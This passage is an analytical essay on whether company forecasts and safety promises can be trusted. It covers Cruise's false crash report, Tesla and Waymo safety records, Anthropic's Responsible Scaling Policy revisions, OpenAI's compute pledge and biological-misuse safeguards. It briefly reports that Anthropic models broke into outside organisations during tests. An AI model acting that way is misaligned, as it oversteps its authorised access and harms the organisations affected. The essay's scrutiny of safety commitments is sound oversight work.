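Sceptics can check what self-driving car developers say against an unusually long record. American companies have promised self-driving cars for a decade, and since 2021 a federal order has required those companies to report crashes involving automated driving. In this industry, a capability claim is nearly the same as a safety assurance. A company that says its car can drive itself across San Francisco is also saying that the car won't hit people on the way, just as a claim that Epic's sepsis tool was accurate was also a promise to patients.

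When a person is there to catch a self-driving car's mistakes, a claim about the car's capability is not the same as a claim about its safety. Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and remains responsible. At Level 4, the car needs no driver, but only in certain areas or conditions. Cruise and Waymo built Level 4 taxis. The software in Tesla owners' cars is Level 2, so its safety also depends on the driver.

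### Cruise

In the summer of 2023 Cruise, the robotaxi subsidiary of General Motors (GM), took out full-page newspaper advertisements saying that humans are terrible drivers and that its own cars caused far fewer collisions. On 2 October a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her as well. The car then pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her underneath. According to Cruise, the software had wrongly classified the frontal collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over, which makes sense after a side impact but not with a person trapped under the car. The safety failure was therefore also a failure of the car's ability to recognize what had happened.

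Michigan Public (2024) reported that Cruise's first explanations to regulators and the public focused on the other driver and left out that the robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian. Cruise had a 45-second video that showed the dragging. According to Electrek (2024), Cruise said that it tried to send regulators the whole video but that internet connectivity problems meant they received only part. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired on the company's behalf to investigate, found no intent to deceive but did find "a failure of leadership within Cruise", as quoted in Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

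In a 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay $500,000. It also agreed to pay $1.5 million to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. The commercial damage was far greater than these payments. California suspended Cruise's licence to run driverless cars, its leaders left, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff, as Fortune (2024) reported. GM stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024.

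One collision, which another driver started, cannot show that Cruise's cars crashed more often than human drivers do, and the statistics Cruise advertised may have been right. But comparisons between robotaxis and human drivers rely on crash reports that the companies write, and Cruise had written a false one. Quinn Emanuel's finding about intent makes little difference here, because anyone who relied on the first account would have been misinformed whether or not Cruise meant to mislead them.

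### Tesla

Tesla has sold Full Self-Driving (FSD) since 2016, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, has repeatedly announced dates by which the cars would need no driver. The table draws on two histories of those dates, La Nouvelle Tribune's *Tesla : promise pour fin 2025, la conduite autonome d'Elon Musk attendra 2027* (2026) and ClubAlfa's *Tesla, la guida (davvero) autonoma slitta al 2027*.

| When | Forecast | Position in late 2026 |
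|---|---|---|
| 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road the next year | Hundreds |
| October 2024 | Unsupervised FSD in Texas and California in 2025 | Not in customers' cars; Tesla's taxis in California still carry safety drivers |
| Early 2025 | Robotaxis in Austin in June 2025 | Opened on time, with safety operators on board |
| July 2025 | Unsupervised personal use in some areas by the end of 2025 | Did not happen |
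| April 2026 | Customers' cars in the fourth quarter of 2026 at the earliest | Postponed |
| October 2026 | First customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027 | Not yet due |

The latest forecast also promises less than the earlier ones. Owners will be able to add their cars to a Tesla-managed taxi fleet, and the cars will drive unsupervised only inside that fleet's zones. *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026) calls the fleet "tiny". It operates in parts of six metropolitan areas, mostly on slower roads, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US*. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, acknowledged that safety was the bottleneck, ClubAlfa reports. Tesla has therefore missed its capability forecasts at least partly because it could not yet assure that the cars were safe.

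From May 2021, Tesla's website advertised "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and described a system that could make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ruled in December 2025 that the names were misleading and broke state law. According to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the cars could not operate autonomously when the advertisements appeared and still could not. Electrek (2026) quotes the judge's finding that the naming followed a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers".

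The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV instead threatened to suspend only the dealer licence, and withdrew the threat in February 2026 after Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing, according to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). Tesla had already renamed the other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It nevertheless sued to overturn the ruling, arguing that it tells customers several times during a purchase that the features do not make a car autonomous. Tech Times' *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Autopilot, Full Self-Driving Marketing Restrictions* (2026) adds that Tesla had recently lost a $243 million case over a 2019 crash, and that its marketing of Autopilot was closely scrutinised in that case.

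Tesla did better against its customers. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reported that in October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let Californian buyers sue as a group over the self-driving claims. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*, the court did so because nothing proved that all the buyers had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware. The ruling was about whether the buyers could sue together, so it doesn't show that the statement was true.

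Ott reports in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* that Tesla has told regulators and courts it repeatedly warns drivers that the system cannot drive by itself. This warning contradicts the impression the product names give and is closer to the truth. It is also a safety assurance, because it implies that an attentive driver will catch whatever the software gets wrong.

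#### Risk per mile

The thought that Teslas cannot really drive themselves should alarm people who use the system anyway, though a sceptic may find it comforting. The risk per mile is the rate at which the software makes dangerous mistakes, multiplied by the share that the driver fails to correct. In an invented example, a believer expects one dangerous mistake every 100,000 miles and a driver who misses one in 100 of them, which gives one crash in 10 million miles. A sceptic who expects a mistake every 20,000 miles, with the same driver, gets one crash in 2 million, five times the believer's rate. If the driver also grows inattentive and misses one mistake in 20, there is a crash every 400,000 miles.

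Many people do use FSD. Tesla counts 1.74 million active subscriptions, including outright purchases, according to ClubAlfa. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *特斯拉：预计明年二季度让车主车辆接入自动驾驶出租车车队* reports that more than three quarters of Tesla's new buyers in North America chose the supervised version in the third quarter of 2026. Doubts about Musk's dates, by contrast, lower the harm to expect. Someone who expected few driverless Teslas in 2020 was right to expect few accidents from them. Total harm is the number of miles multiplied by the risk per mile, and a sceptic can reasonably lower the estimate of miles while raising the estimate of risk per mile.

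In October 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into cars that ran red lights or entered oncoming lanes with Tesla's FSD engaged. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, which involved 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Several incidents happened at a single junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests a repeatable fault, and Tesla has since taken action there. NHTSA is also examining whether the car's unexpected moves leave the driver enough time to intervene.

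A second inquiry, into glare, dust and other conditions that blind the cameras, covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software did not detect that its view had deteriorated, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla estimated that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes had the cars carried it. The company said publicly in April 2025 that a breakthrough in "direct photon-counting" eliminated the problem with glare. Almost a year later, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the agency still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

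Drivers may also pay less attention as the software gets better at routine driving. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* describes a Tesla that drove through a closed section of a Californian motorway in October 2026 and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he was asleep with FSD engaged, which would mean that no one was supervising it. Investigators have not confirmed that FSD was on.

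Tesla says that cars using FSD have about one ninth as many major collisions as human drivers. The pseudonymous critic Motorhead (2026) disputes this in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, counting 950 crashes with airbag deployments in the first nine months of 2026 and arguing that crashes grew faster than miles. A less partisan source needs to check that analysis. A simpler problem with Tesla's figure is that it measures the software and a supervising human together, largely on motorways, which are easier than city streets, so it cannot show how safe the car would be alone.

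The crash count may be too low. In August 2025 NHTSA (2025) began examining why Tesla had submitted some crash reports late. Tesla blamed a data collection fault, which it said it had since fixed. In its 2026 visibility report, the agency added that limits in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting. In November 2026 Hill and Parkinson (2026) found federal records of three more fatal crashes in which Autopilot or FSD was engaged, but redactions limited what the public could learn about them.

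None of the federal inquiries has found the system defective. In July 2026, NHTSA was still requesting information about poor visibility (NHTSA, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). It has since begun two more reviews. One examines how Tesla certified that the Cybercab, a taxi without a steering wheel or pedals, meets federal safety standards (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). In the other, NHTSA will decide whether to act on a petition, based on a few videos, alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed through school zones (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026).

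### Waymo

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, claims that its taxis need no driver and crash much less often than human drivers do. The company has as much to gain from being believed as Cruise had, but it has published its crash comparisons in enough detail for others to test them.

*Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, an early study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 7.14 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles up to the end of October 2023, the month of the Cruise collision. Waymo's cars were in 0.41 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, against 2.80 for human drivers, a reduction of about 85%. Waymo's rate was based on only about three crashes, so the result was promising but far from precise.

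Waymo's own researchers wrote the next major study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered 56.7 million miles and appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. They divided crashes into eleven types and built the human benchmark from police-reported crashes and state figures for miles driven. They matched the benchmark to the places and kinds of road where Waymo operates. Without this matching, a taxi that avoided difficult streets would look safer than it was.

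Injury crashes at intersections fell by 96%, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99%. Human Progress also lists reductions from the study of 93% for single-vehicle crashes, 92% for crashes involving pedestrians, 82% each for those involving cyclists and motorcyclists, and 74% for side impacts. Driving slowly and being hit less hard would be unlikely, alone, to produce such large reductions across so many types of crash. However, Waymo supplies the mileage, and peer reviewers can check a method but do not audit a company's records.

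By September 2026 Waymo was claiming 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries (Carscoops, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, 2026). On its public data page, Waymo equates this to 55 fewer crashes, which implies that its cars had about three where human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, even if the estimate for human drivers is exact. The 82% reduction in all injury crashes is more reliable because it implies about 185 crashes where human drivers would have had more than 1,000, so chance would move it by only about three percentage points either way.

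In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an outside research body funded by American insurers, confirmed that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. Over roughly 50 million miles, it found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, or 68% fewer for Waymo, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's own figure is a larger reduction of 82%, but it counts only crashes with injuries. The IIHS result also varied by place, and Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as the exception.

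Raw crash counts can make the same record look alarming. Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025, but it had also put many more cars on the road. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports that of the 186 crashes Waymo had reported there by early October 2026, 82 happened while its car was stationary, and over 80% caused no apparent injury. The article also describes three fatal collisions involving Waymo cars, and Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. Experts told the newspaper that the data still reflect limited operating conditions. Deaths are especially hard to assess because only a little over one occurs per 100 million miles driven on American roads.

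Limited conditions are a bigger problem for Tesla's own robotaxi figures. In October 2026 the company reported no injuries in 3.11 million driverless miles. At Kusano and colleagues' rate for human drivers, that distance would have produced eight or nine injury crashes, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But Tesla's driverless taxis drive mainly on slow streets, and the total leaves out miles with safety monitors on board, as AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*, an article written with AI, points out. On the same day Tesla also put its driverless mileage at nearly 2 million by the end of September. The two totals must count different things, unless the taxis covered a million miles in two weeks. Without a benchmark for the same streets, the absence of injuries is weak evidence of how the cars would do elsewhere.

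A reader who reacted to Cruise's false report by halving every robotaxi company's claims would have cut Waymo's early 85% figure to about 43%. The IIHS figure of 68% uses a different measure, but it suggests that this discount was too large. The same reader would have treated Waymo's assurance like Tesla's photon-counting announcement, although outsiders could examine the crashes behind Waymo's assurance and the regulator could not establish which Teslas had photon counting. Excessive doubt is also a safety risk, because a passenger who refuses a Waymo will usually travel with a human driver instead, which the evidence so far suggests is more dangerous in most of the places where Waymo operates.

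## Anthropic's forecasts and its Responsible Scaling Policy

Waymo's crash record concerns cars already on the road, but nobody can fully check a forecast or a promise until it falls due, and by then whoever made it may have changed it. Anthropic has published both dated forecasts of what AI will be able to do and detailed promises about how it will respond, so readers can compare the two within a single company.

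Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave both safety assurances and a capability forecast in a talk on 10 March 2025, transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). The interviewer asked him to answer a cynic who thinks the company's talk of a mission is all marketing. Amodei replied that Anthropic had held back its first Claude model for roughly six months, just before ChatGPT appeared, because it was unsure how safe the model was. He also cited the company's safety policy and said of its promises in general, "I think our commitments have held up pretty well". Later in the talk he forecast that AI would soon write nearly all computer code.

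### The coding forecasts

Amodei described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months", which meant between June and September 2025. He added, more cautiously, that AI might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve months, which meant March 2026. He didn't limit either forecast to Anthropic. He expected human programmers to still decide what a program should do and whether its design was secure.

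The first forecast failed if it was about code in general. Fortune (2026) reported in January 2026, four months after the later deadline, that AI was writing about 20% to 40% of the code at most businesses other than Anthropic, up from almost nothing three years earlier. Fortune called the forecast largely true at Anthropic, citing the company's statement that Claude had written almost all of a new product, Claude Cowork, though that product is only part of the company's code. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published by the AI safety group Redwood Research about seven months after the talk, charitably assumed that Amodei meant only his own company. Redwood doubted that the forecast had come true even there, although Amodei had since suggested that it had in a conversation with Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce.

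*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 post by Anthropic, reported that Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged (accepted into its shared codebase) in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. If the true share was close to 80%, Anthropic had still not reached Amodei's 90% eight months after his deadline. The figure is self-reported and covers one firm, which makes the tool and presumably uses it more than most. It also does not measure how useful the code is or how long people spend checking it.

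A reader who halved Amodei's figure would have expected AI to be writing 45% of code by September 2025. That was too high for most businesses but far too low for Anthropic, going by what it reported about itself the following spring. A reader who dismissed the forecast as hype and expected AI's share to stay at a few per cent would have been closer than Amodei about most businesses but much less accurate about Anthropic.

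Amodei later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the underlying technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take "a year or two". That margin is reasonable for a long-range forecast, but it would make a three-to-six-month forecast almost impossible to prove wrong.

### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Promises are harder to grade than forecasts. A company may break a promise, which is evidence that its word is unreliable. It may publicly revise the promise before it falls due, which is honest but still removes the protection people were counting on. Or the promise may be worded so loosely that nothing would breach it, in which case it was never good evidence of safety, because a careless company could make it as easily as a careful one.

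Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. "Scaling" means making models more capable, through more computing power or better methods. The policy concerns catastrophes, which Anthropic (2023) defined as devastation that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Its examples were thousands of deaths and hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

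The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2 because the model showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet seem to pose a significant risk of catastrophe. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded half the time on tasks that tested for early signs of an ability to copy itself and survive without human help.

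Each level required safeguards. Anthropic promised that before training an ASL-3 model, it would protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, well enough that criminals would be unlikely to steal them and states could do so only at significant expense. Before releasing such a model, it would have world-class experts try to extract seriously dangerous help from it, and would release it only if the experts failed. The company would test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, and every three months. It set the tests to trigger early, with a margin equivalent to a sixfold increase, so that training would not pass a threshold unnoticed.

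If a model triggered the tests before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written in support of similar British proposals, describes this commitment as perhaps the most notable part of the policy. The 2023 text allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions substantially in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe.

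In terms of the earlier formula, the policy was a promise to reduce f (the chance that safeguards fail) as c (the chance that a system is capable of the harm) increased. A reader who believed the promise did not need to know when dangerous capabilities would arrive, because the safeguards would be ready by then. The promise was therefore more valuable than a statement about current safeguards, but only while Anthropic kept the policy in force.

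### The revisions around ASL-3

Anthropic loosened its testing rules in October 2024. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), it replaced the fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, dropped the sixfold margin, and lengthened the testing interval from three months to six. Anthropic said the shorter interval had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing.

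On 31 March 2025, three weeks after Amodei's talk, Anthropic withdrew a more important promise, made in 2023, to define ASL-4 before it reached ASL-3. The promise was meant to ensure that the company never reached one level without knowing what the next involved. Anthropic now called this an unnecessary complication, saying that dangerous capabilities do not naturally arrive in neat levels. In May it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company might have abandoned one of its earliest promises.

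In its 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to defining ASL-4 capabilities and the tests for them. In its announcement of the policy, it also committed to writing the ASL-4 safeguards before it reached ASL-3. By May 2025 the policy included a higher threshold for weapons, which a model would cross if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme to develop them, but Anthropic had left the matching safeguards to "a future update". It had therefore done much of what the 2023 policy required, but had not written the safeguards promised in the announcement.

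The old promise may not have applied yet. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* also appeared, quoted Anthropic's description of the ASL-3 measures as "precautionary and provisional". The company had not determined that Claude Opus 4 had definitely crossed the threshold. Even if it had, Anthropic removed the promise before the release and recorded the change, so it revised the promise rather than breaking it. The revision was easy to miss, however, because Anthropic's version history page did not explicitly mention it. According to Obsolete, readers could find it only in a linked document showing the edits.

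In its last policy revision before ASL-3, on 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of thieves that its security measures had to stop. It announced the ASL-3 protections eight days later. The previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new one excluded every "sophisticated" insider, defined as anyone with lasting access to the systems that process model weights, or with the right to request temporary access. Anthropic argued that the weapons risk at this level came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a trick for getting past the safeguards than from theft. It added that relatively few employees would be capable of theft, but gave no number.

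Critics objected that a company should not weaken a safety standard days before it has to meet it. Anthropic's reasoning about theft may be right, but the timing makes it hard to tell whether the company changed its mind about the risk or found that it could not meet the original standard in time. Either way, a reader who knew only that Anthropic had "activated ASL-3" would have overestimated the protection, because ASL-3 now required less than it had two weeks earlier.

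### Version 3.0 and the end of the pause pledge

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced the whole policy. Anthropic had originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

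Anthropic still promises to delay its work in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that the catastrophic risk is under control, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good protections. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Outsiders will usually know even less, so they would struggle to show that Anthropic had broken the new promise.

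Version 3.0 also added a requirement that Anthropic publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and a roadmap of safety targets, which the company calls public goals rather than hard commitments. The new rules also require outside experts to review a risk report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information that matters to the assessment.

Anthropic (2026) explained the change in a post the same day, saying that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Governments had acted slowly, and some of the protections needed at higher levels looked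 impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cites a report by the research institute RAND that describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". The company could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

Anthropic also argues in the policy document that if one developer pauses while others press on, the least careful developers will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It concedes that this situation had not yet arisen. The argument is serious because a lone pause might well fail to reduce the total risk. But every developer can say the same about its rivals, and if they all do, nobody will pause. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, had warned two months earlier that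 standards could weaken across the industry if companies measured their own risks against their competitors'. The competition of 2026 was also predictable. A pledge to pause was always going to be hardest to keep when rivals were pressing ahead, which is also when the public would have most needed it.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, defends the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He writes that the company could always revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepts that readers could easily have thought the policy was binding. The May 2025 version supports him, since a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent protections. The emergency exception of 2023 was much narrower, so the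 pledge Anthropic dropped in 2026 was already weaker than the one it made in 2023.

Anthropic revised this promise openly, announcing and explaining the change before the company had reached the higher levels. The changelog in a later edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions between 2 April and 8 July 2026, for a total of eight in less than three years.

Suppose, with invented figures, that safeguards would fail half the time without the promised measures and 5% of the time with them. A reader who is sure the promise will last puts f at 0.05. A reader who thinks it has an even chance of lasting until a dangerous model arrives should put f at 0.275, more than five times as high, even without suspecting anyone of lying. The later dangerous capabilities arrive, the more revisions a promise made today will have to survive, so sceptics who expect those capabilities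 to take decades have an extra reason to doubt promised policies.

### Whether the policy constrained Anthropic

The policy affected Anthropic's actions. In his March 2025 talk, Amodei said that Anthropic's models might reach ASL-3 that year, and about ten weeks later the company activated the ASL-3 safeguards. The rules then in force required Anthropic to treat a model as though it had crossed a threshold unless the company could show that it had not, so uncertainty led to more protection. A company that wanted only to look safe could have interpreted its ambiguous tests as showing that the model was below the threshold and released it under the old safeguards.

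Anthropic credits the policy with pushing it to develop better filters for users' requests and the model's answers. (The section on biological misuse examines how well they worked.) It also reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and GovAI agrees that such frameworks became a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic says it met the ASL-3 standard at reasonable cost. This is good evidence that the company keeps its promises when the cost is reasonable, but much weaker evidence about what it would do if keeping one meant falling behind. Its account of the policy's successes does not mention a pause in training.

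Anthropic stopped some of its work in the summer of 2026, after its models had broken into outside organisations during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August, it reported that it had halted external evaluations of hacking ability and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models learn by trial and reward, for several weeks. Pausing training sets a company back in a race, so this counts against the view that Anthropic's talk of caution is only for show. However, the account is Anthropic's own, and the pause covered only part of its training. Anthropic also stopped after something had gone wrong, whereas its 2023 pledge was to stop beforehand. The delay commitments in version 3.0 would not obviously have required the pause, because they depend on how Anthropic's models and protections compare with its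 rivals'. The episode is therefore better evidence of the company's willingness to stop after a failure than of the force of its written policy.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

OpenAI made a simpler promise in July 2023. It pledged that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to aligning AI systems much smarter than people. It gave the work to a new Superalignment team, then disbanded the team in May 2024 after both leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to the promised share.

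If those sources were right, OpenAI came closer to breaking its promise than Anthropic did to breaking any of those described above. But OpenAI could in principle still keep it without the team, because the four years run until July 2027 and 20% of the compute it had in mid-2023 became a much smaller share of its total as it bought more chips. Although the promise contained a number, outsiders would need the company's own records to tell whether it was kept.

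### Two outside gradings

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) graded 16 companies on eight promises they made to the American government in 2023 and 2024. The promises included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights and reporting publicly on safety. The researchers split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point for each one that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met.

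OpenAI scored highest at 83%, Apple scored lowest at 13% and the average was 53%. Anthropic was among the six highest-scoring companies, which all got at least 60%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise by securing its weights without publishing the details, and only one of the eight promises required public reporting. The researchers complain that the wording was often vague and that nobody set up a way to monitor what the companies did. As a result, the public cannot tell whether the companies kept many of these promises.

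In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues published a rating of the promises in 12 AI developers' safety frameworks. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, most of which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, the median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A company that matched the best practice found in any of the 12 frameworks on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the use of standards from older industries doesn't fully explain the low scores.

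The frameworks did especially badly at defining how much risk is too much. Every company scored below 25%, often because its framework used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. Most also used noncommittal phrases like "may consider" when describing major steps such as pausing development. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification. They acknowledge that their scoring involves subjective judgement, and it covers what companies wrote down, which may differ from what the companies do.

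OpenAI's 83% and Anthropic's 34% are not comparable. The first measures how much of a loosely worded set of promises a company can show it has carried out, and the second measures how demanding and precise a company's own promises are, so a vague promise raises the first score and lowers the second. Companies also have an incentive to stay vague because specific promises are easier to check. Anthropic wrote the most specific framework of the 12 developers, which gave critics more commitments to hold it to. A reader who only counted retreats would end up trusting the companies that had promised least. The 34% is also out of date, since Stelling and colleagues published it before version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which weakened the commitment to pause.

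## Biological misuse: claimed danger and claimed safeguards

Biological weapons were the main reason Anthropic first applied the stricter safeguards in its scaling policy. Until the spring of 2025, the leading developers said their models could not give dangerous help with such weapons. Between May and August, Anthropic and OpenAI said they could no longer rule this out, and xAI reported that its model beat human experts on biology tests. All three said that safeguards made release acceptable. Outsiders have since tested both the capability claims and the safety assurances.

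### What the developers claimed

In May 2025 Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. It had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them, and wrote that it might remove them if further tests showed that it did not. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began work on the protections when its latest model did not require them, because it expected later models to.

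Anthropic intends these safeguards only to stop the model from guiding someone through a long series of steps towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if that guidance adds to what people could manage without such a model. It doesn't try to withhold single facts that anyone can look up. Classifiers check requests and answers in real time. Anthropic predicted that people would find ways past them, and it runs a bounty programme that invites outsiders to look.

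On 17 July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI treated it as "High" in biology and chemistry, the level in its internal rules for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could do this and was taking a precaution. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the agent without such safeguards. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, it took the same precaution and again said it lacked definitive evidence.

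xAI released Grok 4 that July without a safety report, as Fortune (2025) noted at the time. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August, is bolder about the model's abilities than either rival's announcement. On a test of troubleshooting in virology, two versions of Grok 4 scored 60% and 71%, against 22% for human experts, and xAI described the model's biology as "expert-level". It added that such scores measure knowledge that could enable weapons development and do not necessarily mean more risk. With its filters and other safeguards in place, xAI judged the overall risk to be low. In xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), published that December, the company warned that advanced models without any safeguards could lower the barrier to building such weapons.

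Anthropic and OpenAI reported only that they could not rule out that their models were dangerous. That is a weaker claim than saying the models are dangerous, and it is harder to dismiss as hype. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, praised OpenAI in *Risky Business* for acting without definitive evidence and for publishing a detailed system card. A reader can accept that the precaution was sensible and still doubt that the models would help an attacker much.

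### Whether the models help novices in a laboratory

Boaz Barak of OpenAI, quoted in *GPT Agent Is Standing By*, acknowledged that some people think the models offer only what a web search would find. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested almost exactly that claim in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI.

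Both groups spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a Massachusetts laboratory between June and August 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. The main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial tested their abilities but not the safeguards. It therefore bears on c in the earlier formula, but not on f.

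| Measure | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Core sequence, actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing cells, actual result | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Four people with AI and five without it completed the core sequence. Forecasters had expected AI to more than double the success rate. They had also expected both groups to find the work much easier than they did.

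AI did seem to help with parts of the work. Participants who had it succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner than those who didn't, and a larger share of them reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a modest hindrance, no effect and a substantial benefit. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the result they had planned to measure.

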